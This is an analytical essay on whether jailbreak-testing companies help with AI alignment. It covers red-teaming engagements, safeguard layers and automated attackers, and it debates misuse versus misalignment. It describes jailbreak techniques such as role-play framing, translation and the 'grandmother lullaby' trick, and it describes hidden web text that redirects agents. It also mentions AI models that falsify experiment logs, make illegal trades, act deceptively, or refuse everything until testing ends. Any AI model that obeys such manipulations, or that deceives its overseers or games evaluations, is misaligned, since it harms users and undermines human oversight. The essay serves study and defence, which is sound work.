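# Jailbreak-testing companies and the alignment problem: lasting contribution or temporary patch?

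## What jailbreaks are and what testing companies sell

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes an AI model do something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. The companies that build the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others, usually called "the labs") train them to refuse requests for help with weapons, hacking and fraud, and users have looked for ways around those refusals ever since. A small industry now looks for them too, for a fee and with the model owner's permission. Security people call these permitted attacks red teaming. Testing companies are businesses outside the labs that sell red teaming or protection based on the results.

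Some critics expect better models to put jailbreak-testing companies out of business. Others think the companies' work never addressed the hard part of AI safety. The two complaints often appear together, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of what a jailbreak is, what defenses models have against it, and what the companies sell.

### Jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and injections

A jailbreak is a way of getting an AI model to do something it has been set up to refuse. For example, a supermarket might configure its recipe assistant to discuss only cooking. The assistant declines a customer's question about income tax, but when the customer asks for a short play in which a chef explains income tax to an apprentice, it writes the play, including the tax advice. *Explained*, Kumari's November 2026 primer, traces this weakness to two conflicting aims. Developers build a model to follow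 instructions, then add safety training so that it refuses some of them, and that training may not cover every way of framing a request. Role play, odd spellings, translation and gradual steering over several exchanges all exploit this gap.

A universal jailbreak is a reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a whole domain. If the same kitchen play also gets the recipe assistant to talk about football, car repair and divorce law, with only the topic swapped, the customer has a universal jailbreak for off-topic questions. Testers use different thresholds. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, counts an attack as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, according to its press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Anthropic, in a two-month red-teaming exercise that the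 programmer Simon Willison describes on his weblog, gave participants ten forbidden questions and accepted only a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten. Counts of universal jailbreaks from different testers therefore aren't directly comparable.

A jailbreak's breadth matters because a person planning something serious has many questions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, has included breadth in a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that a jailbreak scores zero for scope if it works for only one specific action or target, and three if it carries over to at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign.

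In indirect prompt injection, the attacker never talks to the model. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes it as hiding instructions in content that an AI agent will come across during a task. (An agent is a model that can browse, use software and act on someone's behalf.) Suppose a shopper asks an agent to compare garden chairs, and one shop has put invisible text on its page telling any AI reader to recommend its chair. The agent recommends that chair, and the shopper may never find out why. This goes from a nuisance to a security hole when the agent can read a company's mail and move its money.

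### The layers of safeguards

A lab can place several obstacles between a harmful request and a harmful answer. The innermost is refusal training. After a model has learned to produce language, the lab trains it further to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so every copy of the model includes the effects of this training.

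Developers also use classifiers, separate models that read what goes in and what comes out. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the best-known design. The developer writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden categories of content, and uses it to generate many artificial training examples. One classifier trained on these examples reads the user's input. Another reads the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway. The output classifier catches many attacks whose prompts look innocent, and the input classifier catches prompts written to smuggle an answer past the output classifier. Classifiers can also block harmless requests, such as an ordinary question from a student of nuclear physics, as Communications of the ACM notes in *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*.

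Monitoring covers more than a single exchange. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, lists three ways to spot users seeking dangerous capabilities: classifiers that score the probability of harm, readings of the model's internal activity, and manual audits of the text. What monitoring finds can lead to the last layer, restrictions on the user, up to an account ban. Bans hinder attackers most when finding a jailbreak takes many attempts, because the attacker has to keep an account open throughout the search.

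None of this makes a system unbreakable, and the people who build it don't claim it does. Communications of the ACM repeats the practical question posed by Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic: "How much effort would it take to get one of these jailbreaks through?"

These layers matter to the dispute about alignment because only refusal training is part of the model. The others belong to the service around it, and someone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights) can run it without them. So when a tester reports that an attack on a commercial system failed, it may be that a classifier blocked the attack and the model's own refusals are no better than before.

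### Between misuse and misalignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, including in situations they did not train it for. Some definitions are less specific about whose aims count. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call a system aligned, as a first approximation, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. This ambiguity usually doesn't matter, but it does in a jailbreak, because the designer wants the system to refuse and the user wants it to answer.

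Shah and colleagues classify dangers by who the adversary is. They distinguish misuse, in which a user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent, from misalignment, in which the AI system itself knowingly causes harm the developer did not intend, with no attacker needed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly puts malicious use and loss of control under separate headings.

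Under this classification, a jailbreak looks like misuse because a person with bad intentions causes it, and Shah and colleagues treat resistance to jailbreaks as a defence against misuse. By the definition above, it is also a failure of alignment, even if the model has no harmful aim of its own. The developer trained the model to refuse that person, and it didn't refuse. The model had learned a rule that matched the intended one on the training examples but differed from it on an unfamiliar prompt.

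People who agree on these facts interpret them in opposite ways. In *Alignment will happen by default*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that jailbreaks confuse a model about how to trade helpfulness against harmlessness but "don't turn it evil". *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a 2026 post, argues that the history of jailbreaking is evidence against the hope that alignment gets easy with scale.

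Indirect prompt injection fits the scheme even less well, because the user is innocent and the model obeys a hostile stranger over the person it is working for. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap and leave gaps, and for jailbreaks the overlap affects how people see testing companies. People who class jailbreaks as misuse will see the companies as a branch of computer security, while those who class them as misalignment will see a source of experimental data.

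### Four things for sale

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that stress-tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before release, sells all four of the industry's main products. Its sales pages are a good source for what it offers, but they are weak evidence of how well the products work.

Labs buy tests of unreleased models. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan offers to measure how much effort an attacker needs to make a model break its developer's policy, and to compare the result across successive versions of the model, different safeguard settings and rival models. A language model trained on past attacks does part of the testing, and human experts do the rest. The lab gets transcripts it can reproduce, judgements of severity, and raw data on every attempt. It also gets something to cite in its system card, the report a lab publishes on a model's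 capabilities and risks, and Gray Swan openly presents this as a selling point.

Enterprises buy tests of finished applications. A bank that builds a customer assistant on a lab's model adds its own instructions, documents and software connections, and any of these can introduce a vulnerability that the lab had no reason to test for. Gray Swan's automated product, Shade, attacks the exact configuration the client plans to deploy. According to Gray Swan's *Find Your AI Vulnerabilities Before an Attack*, it can run automatically each time the client's programmers change the system. Buyers include firms releasing their first AI product to customers and teams with an upcoming audit.

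Enterprises also buy runtime filters, which sit in front of an application while it is in use. Gray Swan's filter, Cygnal, reads inputs and outputs and blocks the bad ones, as a lab's own classifiers do. Gray Swan advertises "the highest block rate, lowest false positive rate, and lowest latency on the market" but gives no figures alongside the claim. Its *Close the AI Attack Surface* says that the company's tests also add to the filter's defenses: "Every vulnerability Shade finds becomes a defense Cygnal enforces."

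The fourth product is attack data, which Gray Swan collects through contests on its Arena, where members of the public compete for cash by trying to make models break their rules. Kahn reports that the largest contest so far, on indirect prompt injection, opened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Sponsors learn how well their models withstand a crowd of attackers, and Gray Swan adds to a stock of attacks that it can use to train its automated attacker and its filter. The company claims more than three million attempts from over 23,000 people, while Kahn put the community at about 15,000, based on membership of the contest's chat channel. Few clients could assemble a crowd of either size themselves, which is much of the reason to buy from an outsider.

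### One engagement, from contract to fix

OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors, and Gray Swan describes the stages of its private red teaming. Both accounts are incomplete, and terms surely vary, but together they show fairly well how outside testing of an unreleased model works.

A testing engagement starts with a non-disclosure agreement. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the tester's findings are confidential information. The tester may use them in non-commercial research, but only after OpenAI has reviewed and approved the text in writing. OpenAI offers testers money or free use of its models, though some decline payment, and says that no payment depends on the results. That rule removes the most direct reason to flatter a client, but testers still have a subtler one, because the client decides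 whom to hire next time.

The two sides then agree on what to attack. Gray Swan's *The Red Team Your AI Hasn't Faced Yet* calls this the threat model, which lists the model, its guardrails, its tools, the documents it can draw on and the places where users interact with it, and ranks the risks by what worries the client most. Rules of engagement set the limits of the test. The lab gives the testers access to an early version of the model and, if the question requires it, to a version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI had its outside testers in biology and cybersecurity work on models with and without safeguards, which lets testers distinguish what the model can do from what the safeguards stop.

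For the attack itself, Shah and colleagues recommend giving the red team advantages that a real attacker would lack, such as full knowledge of the defences or a deliberately loosened filter, because a real attacker might spend far more time. They also recommend separating the red team from the people who built the defences, so that the two don't share blind spots. Hiring an outside company is one way to do this.

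At the end, the client receives an executive summary, reproducible transcripts, a severity rating for each finding and a prioritized list of repairs. The client is responsible for making the repairs. A lab may add the successful attacks to its refusal training or retrain a classifier on them, while an enterprise may restrict what its agent can access or require a person to approve sensitive actions. The client can then use the transcripts to replay the attacks and see whether they still work.

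### Testers who are not companies

Non-profits and governments also test for jailbreaks, often on the same projects as companies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic et al., 2026), which presents a newer version of Anthropic's classifiers, thanks FAR.AI, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, for attacking various versions of the system, and the security company HackerOne for operational support.

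FAR.AI's most visible work is its public *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which runs the same widely available attacks against competing models in hacking and weapons-related domains. It publishes the results by name, alongside a minimum standard for safeguards. A company under a non-disclosure agreement can't publish such results for a client's unreleased model. The UK AI Security Institute answers to a government, which wants to know about dangerous capabilities whether or not anyone would pay to find out.

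These groups have become harder to tell apart by their methods and even their publicity, though. The Institute held an agent red-teaming challenge on Gray Swan's platform, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped raise the prize pool to $170,000, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*. In December 2026 Gray Swan launched its own public tracker of 17 benchmarks, which it says it funds independently, iAfrica reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The groups' incentives still differ, because Gray Swan, unlike a government institute, sells a filter against the kind of attack it finds.

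### Obsolescence and irrelevance

The obsolescence charge is a forecast that the work of testing companies will not be needed, because models will become hard to jailbreak or labs will do all the testing themselves. The irrelevance charge is that, because of what jailbreaks are, finding them was never work on alignment, though it may be useful against criminals.

Garriga-Alonso makes two claims about jailbreaks, either of which could be true without the other. He says that they don't make a model evil, and he expects them to go away as capabilities grow, though he grants that the scaling research he cites on the second point is "basically a wash".

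| | Irrelevance true: jailbreaks reveal little about alignment | Irrelevance false: jailbreaks reveal how alignment training fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Obsolescence true: the work dries up** | The companies sold a patch for a passing security fault. | The companies helped labs learn why refusals fail. The labs absorbed the lesson and stopped needing them. |
| **Obsolescence false: the work goes on** | Attackers keep finding ways in and clients keep paying, as they do for locks. Misalignment is a job for others. | The companies have lasting work, and their findings help with alignment as well. |

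In the top-right cell, a testing company could do important work on alignment and lose its market as a direct result. This outcome is easy to overlook because a business that closes looks like one that failed. In the bottom-left cell, the companies are a permanent security trade. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give a reason to take this possibility seriously. A system that faithfully serves human goals will also serve bad ones if the wrong people direct it, so they count robustness among the things even aligned AI would need.

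Evidence on obsolescence includes how the cost of finding jailbreaks changes from one generation of models to the next, and who finds them. The charge of irrelevance depends on whether the flaw that lets a jailbreak work also makes a model misbehave when nobody is attacking it. In July 2026, FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks in four leading models and found none in two of them. That is some evidence about obsolescence, at least at those two labs, but almost none about irrelevance, since a good classifier would produce the same result whatever the underlying model had learned.

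## The case that AI labs will make jailbreak testing obsolete

Four arguments support the forecast that jailbreak-testing companies will run out of work. Only one depends on models getting smarter. The other three are about what labs want, what they control and how much of the attacking they can automate.

### What labs have that outsiders lack

Labs have good commercial reasons to fix jailbreaks. They sell their models to businesses, and no bank wants an assistant that a stranger can talk into approving a refund. A model that helps someone commit a serious crime could also expose its developer to lawsuits, tighter regulation and bad press. According to VentureBeat, each leading lab already wants to prove its models' security through its own red-teaming process. The incentive should grow as models become more capable. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff writes that labs have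 been putting capabilities ahead of security, which he thinks makes sense because security only becomes a problem once models are capable.

Labs also control almost everything a repair requires. A lab has the weights, so it can retrain the model. It sees the traffic, so it can spot a working attack that nobody reported, then tighten a classifier or close the attacker's account. An outside company can only write a report. Schulhoff, who runs the prompt-injection contest HackAPrompt, puts it bluntly: "Only labs can prevent harmful information generation from the models they build." If a shop adds a filter to stop its chatbot explaining explosives, a determined user can ask the underlying model somewhere else. He sees no sense in anyone but a frontier lab red-teaming a bare model, though he does recommend testing how a company's own software connects to one. (He sells red-teaming courses and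 private engagements himself.)

Labs also get many chances to learn. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Garriga-Alonso, who thinks alignment is easier than people expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". Most jailbreaks so far have been failures of that kind. But a lab can only learn from the failures it knows about. Its traffic only shows attacks people have already used, so it could miss one that a careful attacker is saving for a single occasion.

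Automation could also help make jailbreak testing obsolete. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack each other in more than 600 pairings. The attacker wrote a prompt, read the target's reply and a judge model's score, and tried again, up to 25 times for each forbidden request. Models with better general abilities were better attackers. Attackers did well against targets no more capable than themselves, but their success rate dropped sharply when the target was more capable.

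If that pattern holds, it favors labs. A lab can train the refusals out of a copy of its newest model and use that copy as the attacker before anyone outside has access to the model. A testing company that depends on public models would have an older, weaker attacker unless the lab gave it early access to the new one.

Panfilov and colleagues also conclude that human red teamers may become ineffective, since people don't get more capable with each model release. This conclusion is less well supported. All the attackers in the study were models imitating human tactics, and the researchers placed a human on the curve by assigning a score of 0.898 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. But attack success tracked scores in subjects such as psychology more closely than scores in science and mathematics, so an average across subjects may be a poor guide to how good someone is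 at manipulation.

Researchers also disagree about how good automated attackers already are. Panfilov and colleagues cite work in which the best automated attackers matched experienced human red teamers. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that manual attacks still beat automated ones at finding the worst cases. Models have improved a lot since both papers first appeared, so any human lead is probably smaller now.

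### Jailbreaks as confusion

The most ambitious of the four arguments is that smarter models will be better at resisting jailbreaks. Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, makes it in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* He thinks jailbreaks confuse a model rather than make it evil, so he expects better judgement to solve the problem. The recipe assistant wrote a play about income tax because it failed to recognize that the play gave tax advice, not because it had turned against the supermarket. A more capable model would be more likely to recognize this.

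Part of Garriga-Alonso's evidence comes from an experiment by Apollo, a group that tests models for deception, in which a model acting as a stock trader sometimes made an illegal insider trade. The rate of misbehavior fell to almost 0% when instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to almost 100% when they strongly encouraged it. He infers that the model was trying to balance helpfulness against harmlessness, and followed instructions when they specified the balance. This is decent evidence that models follow clear rules, but weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because there the developer has already stated the rule and the attacker tries to make a forbidden request look like something else.

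The scaling research Garriga-Alonso cites doesn't help his argument much either, as he admits. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) that size alone gave no reliable protection, though larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on successful attacks. FAR.AI's presentation *State of Jailbreaks* attributes the improvement in safeguards to effort and investment, not capability. This weakens his argument, but a motivated lab could still put in the effort needed to make jailbreak testing obsolete.

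Others share his expectation. A contributor to *the weakest model in the selector*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, predicts an AI so smart and so aware of its own goals that a human attacker would find it "functionally impossible" to manipulate. The prediction doesn't cover attackers who use an AI of their own.

Some of the objections to Garriga-Alonso's post on LessWrong bear directly on testing. One reader pointed out that open-weight models trail the leading ones by about half a year, and asked whether he foresaw jailbreak resistance so strong that even retraining an open model wouldn't break it. Garriga-Alonso said no, and that he expects defenders to keep having the best models and to use them to stop attackers. Another reader asked about future models that go on learning after release. He thought these would be vulnerable to prompt injection, but that adversarial training, jailbreak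 classifiers and more reminders not to obey every instruction could fix it. Somebody has to attack each of those defenses to see whether it works, so even his optimistic future includes a good deal of testing.

A third reader reported that the newest models would readily explain how someone could misuse the findings of certain published papers, and that earlier models weren't capable enough to do this. This is one person's anecdote, but it is plausible, because the people who write a filter's rules can't list a danger they haven't thought of, and a more capable model can identify more dangers.

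Garriga-Alonso also warns that people who work on a problem have an incentive to exaggerate it. That is certainly true of testing companies, but labs have an incentive to downplay the problem because they have products to sell.

### Two meanings of "solved"

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "solved", which can mean strictly that no jailbreaks exist or, in an economic sense, that finding one costs an attacker more than it is worth.

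AI labs probably can't make jailbreak testing obsolete in the strict sense, at least for defenses that rely on filters. According to Quanta Magazine, cryptographers have shown that a filter less powerful than the language model it protects always leaves gaps an attacker can exploit. In principle, an attacker could disguise a request so that the model can decode it but the filter can't.

Ordinary security needs only the economic sense. A bank card's PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so anyone could find it by trying them all. But if the cash machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses, a thief who guesses at random has a 3 in 10,000 chance. A 128-bit cryptographic key doesn't need a lockout, because an attacker would have to try about 2^127 keys on average, a number with 39 digits. Nobody considers the PIN or the key broken just because a correct guess exists.

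The same reasoning works for jailbreaks. Suppose each attempt costs an attacker *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. The attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected cost is *c*/*p*. If a jailbreak is worth *V* to the attacker, searching for one makes financial sense only when *c*/*p* is less than *V*.

A lab can lower *p* with refusal training and classifiers, and it can raise *c* by closing accounts. As an invented example, suppose one attempt in 10,000 works and each attempt costs five cents. The expected cost of a successful jailbreak is $500. Now suppose the lab closes an account after 20 suspicious attempts and each new account costs $10 to set up. The attacker needs about 500 accounts, which raises the expected cost to $5,500 even though the model is no better at refusing.

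Anthropic's Sharma takes this view in *Communications of the ACM*, where he says enough effort "deters a lot of people". FAR.AI also takes it in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which expresses robustness as the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

The comparison with PINs and keys makes the labs' position look better than it is, though. A stolen PIN opens only one account, but a universal jailbreak works for anyone who gets a copy, so *V* has to include its value to all those people until the lab patches it. An attacker can also learn from a partial refusal which wording to try next, whereas a thief learns almost nothing about the right PIN from a wrong guess.

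Some attackers also don't much mind extra effort. Schulhoff reports that in live contests, the extra time needed to get past guardrails didn't deter people. Contestants enjoy the challenge, so a fraudster might give up sooner, but someone planning a mass killing could be just as persistent.

Even a lab that has made jailbreaks too expensive to be worthwhile needs to know how much an attack on its system costs. It can only find out by having people or machines attack the system, and it has to test again when the system changes. Jailbreak testing will therefore still be needed, but the lab's own staff could do it.

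### The precedent of image classifiers

The main historical reason for doubt comes from computer vision. In 2013, researchers found that changes to an image's pixels too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel it (*Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes*, 2023). Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Someone who has the classifier's weights can make one by calculating whether brightening or darkening each pixel slightly would push the classifier towards a mistake, shifting the pixels that way, and repeating. Studies usually capped the change, for instance at 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255, so that a cat still looked like a cat.

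Defending against slightly altered images is an unusually well-defined security problem. Researchers agree on what counts as a mistake and how far the attacker can go, and they can measure the results precisely. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) reports that they spent a decade on the problem and wrote hundreds of papers about defenses. Many of the defenses did well in their inventors' own tests but failed against attacks designed to get around them. Detectors for altered images failed in the same way. Rando and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, say that even this version of the problem, which is limited to small changes, remains largely unsolved.

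By 2025 AI agents could break some of these defenses on their own. *AutoAdvExBench* reports that a strong agent succeeded 75% of the time when the defenses were simplified exercises, and 13% of the time when it had to work through the original research code. Today's agents are much better programmers, so the 13% figure is likely out of date.

Rando and colleagues expect language models to be harder to secure than image classifiers. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, and a jailbreak can be any text at all, so defenders have no agreed limit to design around. They also consider an argument that language models should be easier to secure. An image classifier must still recognize guacamole when a picture shows it, whereas a language model could refuse ever to explain how to build a bomb. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions.

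However, the history of image classifiers mostly concerns the strict sense of "solved". Researchers typically gave the attacker the weights and asked whether any adversarial example existed within the cap. This didn't show whether an attack would be profitable, and few criminals seem to have tried to find out. Schulhoff describes a classic demonstration in which tape on a stop sign hides it from a self-driving car, but says he knows of no real-world attacks of this kind. So classifiers remained breakable for more than a decade without causing much harm, as far as he knows, perhaps because nobody had much to gain from fooling them.

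A lab that keeps its model behind an interface also has advantages that defenders in those studies lacked. Attackers can't see the weights, and text doesn't allow the tiny, continuous adjustments that make image attacks easy to calculate. Each attempt passes through the lab's servers, where monitoring may catch it. The lab can also change its defenses without announcing it, so an attack that works one day may fail the next. The image studies are therefore good evidence that jailbreaks will continue to exist, but they tell us little about how much effort finding one will take.

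Open-weight models don't have this protection. To prepare the attackers for their experiment, Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals from 22 such models with a little extra training.

Controlling the interface may help a lab much less against indirect prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need an account that the lab could close. Refusal is also harder to teach. Schulhoff points out that developers can tell a model never to discuss bombs, but an email assistant has to send some emails and not others. He describes a flaw of this type in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. The company twice said it had patched the flaw, and both times testers found it still there.

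Hidden and changing defenses are also harder for anyone else to evaluate. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may resist the average attack better, but warn that researchers can't test closed systems rigorously enough to track progress. They also say that security against the worst attacks has barely improved, a judgement they first made in February 2025. FAR.AI failed to find a universal jailbreak in two leading models in July 2026, which suggests that the best-defended systems have since become harder to break. But FAR.AI's toolkit recombined the building blocks of existing jailbreaks, and many image defenses also withstood existing attacks until someone designed new attacks against them.

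## The case that jailbreaks are not the core alignment problem

The charge of irrelevance doesn't depend on jailbreaks going away. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The core alignment problem is getting a system to hold the aims its developers intend, and to keep holding them as it grows more capable, with no attacker present.
2. A jailbroken model obeys a user against its developer. The harmful aim is the user's.
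3. The usual fix is a filter around the model, which leaves the model's own aims as they were.
4. So neither finding jailbreaks nor fixing them is work on the core problem.

### Whose aim is it?

The forum post *stop posting prompt injections on twitter and calling it "misalignment"*, from the early days of Microsoft's Bing Chat, describes the tricks that get a chatbot to explain bomb-making as "techniques for misuse, not examples of misalignment in the model itself". The post points out that con artists and salespeople regularly trick people into acting against their values, yet nobody concludes that a grandmother who falls for a scam is a danger to humanity.

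Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose went further, arguing that jailbreaks are themselves a way of controlling an AI. On this view, a jailbroken model is close to the opposite of a rogue one, because a person is steering it, even though that person didn't build it. Byrnes (2023) disputes their essay in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

A model can misbehave without being jailbroken. yongzx, in *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, contrasts jailbreaking with a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user. When people then asked it about subjects unrelated to coding, without trying to trick it, it asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively.

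Many cases fall between these two, though. A commenter on *stop posting prompt injections on twitter* suggested judging them by effort. A grandmother who turns violent only when someone drugs her isn't a dangerous person, but one who turns violent at a mild insult is. By that standard, a jailbreak that a user could stumble into by accident is much stronger evidence about a model's aims than one that takes experts weeks. The effort a jailbreak takes would then be some evidence about alignment after all, provided testers measured it on the bare model, without classifiers.

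The post also guesses that OpenAI didn't really care about bomb recipes and mostly wanted to avoid embarrassment. If so, jailbreaks were weak evidence about what a lab could achieve if it tried. The guess was fair for early chatbots, but it is much less plausible now that labs have built dedicated classifiers and paid outsiders to attack them.

The discussion of *eliciting bad contexts*, a post about searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, includes a more technical argument for separating jailbreaks from misalignment. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers before processing it. One contributor cites research in which an attacker who could freely set those numbers at a single position could dictate about 124 tokens of output with a 50% success rate. Attackers who can only choose text have less power, but the contributor thinks they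 can still get any model to say anything if they search long enough. If so, good and bad models can both be made to say terrible things, so this can't be how we tell them apart. Another contributor thinks there is still a sensible distinction between jailbreaks and other inputs that bring out bad behavior, but admits that it is hard to define.

### What a filter changes

The premise about filters is partly true. If a tester finds a gap in the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues describe, and Anthropic retrains a classifier to close it, the underlying model's weights don't change.

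*legitimising ai red teaming by public*, a post in favor of letting the public jailbreak models openly, gives the example of a company that promises its AI will never draw the chief executive kissing an elephant. The company could keep that promise by adding a filter that blocks elephants, without learning anything about how to control the model.

But labs also train models on successful attacks, which changes the weights, so the premise holds for only some repairs. A critic can answer that this training just adds to the phrasings a model refuses and leaves it with a narrower rule than its developer intended (goal misgeneralisation). That may be true, but it is a different argument, and it helps the critic less because it treats jailbreaks as evidence about what the model has learned.

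### Two invented cases

Suppose a lab builds a model to run experiments overnight. Training rewarded the model when experiments came out well, and it learned to pursue good-looking results. The lab adds excellent classifiers and trains the model to refuse every harmful request. Testers attack it for six months without success. Then one night, without any user input, the model deletes the failed runs from the log to make the results look better.

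This case shows that resistance to jailbreaks isn't enough for alignment. A testing company could accurately report that the model withstood every attack, yet the model would still falsify data. It might even be hard for outsiders to steer because its own aims are so firm.

The case doesn't show that resistance to jailbreaks is unnecessary, or how often real models combine good defenses with bad aims. FAR.AI's *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) calls adversarial robustness "a necessary (though not sufficient) condition" for safely deploying AI where it will face adversaries.

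Suppose a hospital has an AI pharmacy assistant whose only goal is the good of the patients. A man who wants to harm one of them breaks into her records and changes her weight from 50 kilograms to 90, then asks the assistant for the right dose of a drug prescribed by weight. The assistant does the arithmetic correctly, and the patient gets nearly twice what she should. A conscientious human pharmacist could have made the same mistake.

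Here a successful attack is no evidence that the model has bad aims, because a set of scales would have helped the patient and better values wouldn't have. The case doesn't show that real jailbreaks work this way, and commenters on *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* disagree about whether they do. One defends the "conned" interpretation with an old trick in which a user claims that his late grandmother used to sing him a weapon recipe as a lullaby. If the story were true, the user would already know the recipe, so repeating it would do no further harm and might comfort him. The commenter concludes that the model's moral reasoning was fine and that the model was simply gullible.

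Another commenter replied that most jailbreaks don't make a model believe anything false. This seems true of at least some jailbreaks. Translating a request into Zulu doesn't disguise what it asks for, and the post claims that models apparently know a request is bad even while they answer it. If so, their problem is worse than gullibility. The two commenters were unsure what share of jailbreaks deceive the model, but one thought that datasets of real-world jailbreaks could answer the question.

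Gullibility is also a bigger problem in software than in people. A reader of *stop posting prompt injections on twitter* noted that nobody is likely to convince your grandmother that she is in a video game and has to hit her neighbor with a colander. The same story might well work on a chatbot connected to a machine holding a colander. An attacker can also stay anonymous and try the story on every copy of the chatbot.

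The two cases show that a model can have either good aims or resistance to jailbreaks without the other. The two may still be related in practice. Doctors take temperatures even though some infections cause no fever and some fevers have other causes. Researchers have to study real models to find out whether jailbreaks are a useful symptom of misalignment.

### Aligning products and aligning superintelligence

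Many people who think jailbreaks aren't central to alignment worry about systems that don't exist yet. Joe Carlsmith, for example, has written a series of essays on solving the alignment problem for "full-blown superintelligences", meaning AI far more capable than any human.

*Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, a 2026 forum post, argues that people use the word "alignment" for two different jobs. Product alignment means getting AI systems to do approximately what you ask. Superintelligence alignment means understanding how to build minds so that things would go well even if those minds became "strongly and generally superhuman". It accepts that product alignment, the easier job, may help with superintelligence alignment, but warns that success at product alignment has given much of the AI safety community a false sense of security.

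Jailbreak testing differs from aligning a superhuman system partly because it depends heavily on being able to repeat experiments and trust the results. With today's products, researchers can run a test, look at the result and try again. A superhuman system that understood its situation could fake the data or produce results designed to persuade the researchers. It could also do so much damage that nobody got a second try. Jailbreak testers make thousands of attempts and mostly take the outputs at face value, so a deceptive system could look safe by refusing everything until the test was over.

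A commenter proposed "local" and "asymptotic" alignment as better terms. A locally aligned system behaves well within a known range of conditions. Asymptotic alignment requires some reason to be confident that uncertainty about the system's alignment shrinks as it does more work. A jailbreak test is at best evidence of local alignment, since it covers only one version of a model and the attacks people tried on it.

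However, the post's own standard for superintelligence alignment makes jailbreaks harder to dismiss. According to the post, a system isn't aligned in the original sense if you can use it to write code that jailbreaks other models and gets them to do dangerous AI research. This standard tests for misuse by a human, so a superintelligence that obeyed anyone who tricked it would fail.

One reader thought this standard unreasonable because a well-meaning model in a sealed environment might rightly write a jailbreak for someone studying how to defend against it. The reply was that a world with strong superintelligence needs a system that nobody can make destroy everything. Another reader suggested that society could prevent that destruction by other means, such as the surveillance it uses for nuclear weapons. Resistance to jailbreaks is part of the hardest version of alignment if the model itself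 has to be impossible to subvert, but it is one security measure among several if surveillance is enough.

The same reader who found the standard unreasonable asked for evidence that today's alignment methods would fail on more capable models, while someone else asked for evidence that they would succeed. The post's author admitted they hadn't explained why each method would fail, and the critics didn't show that any would work. So the distinction between products and superintelligence is a good reason not to infer too much from jailbreak tests, but it doesn't show that lessons from current models won't carry over.

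### Talent and money

Even if jailbreak testing does some good, it could take people away from more valuable work. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* gives several reasons why product work attracts more talent and money than work on superintelligence: it suits the machine-learning skills that labs already know how to hire for, experiments give quick feedback, funders can see results, and the product becomes more useful right away. Jailbreak testing has all of these advantages, since a successful attack is easy to recognize, count and sell. The post estimates that the number of people worldwide working on what look like the main obstacles to surviving superintelligence is in the mid tens, though this is one person's estimate and depends on which obstacles you consider the main ones.

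A related complaint is that jailbreak work addresses the wrong threats. In the comments on *legitimising ai red teaming by public*, a reader argues that security work should start by asking which threats matter, and that the jailbreaking discussion "largely focuses intellectual labor on scenarios that aren't real threats". This is fair when the forbidden output is a rude joke or a recipe that anyone can look up, but much less so when a model could give real help with a biological weapon. The post's author replied that a company able to guarantee that its model never says one thing is better placed to prevent another, and "somewhat" better placed to align AI in general. They disagree about how much better, and neither had a measurement.

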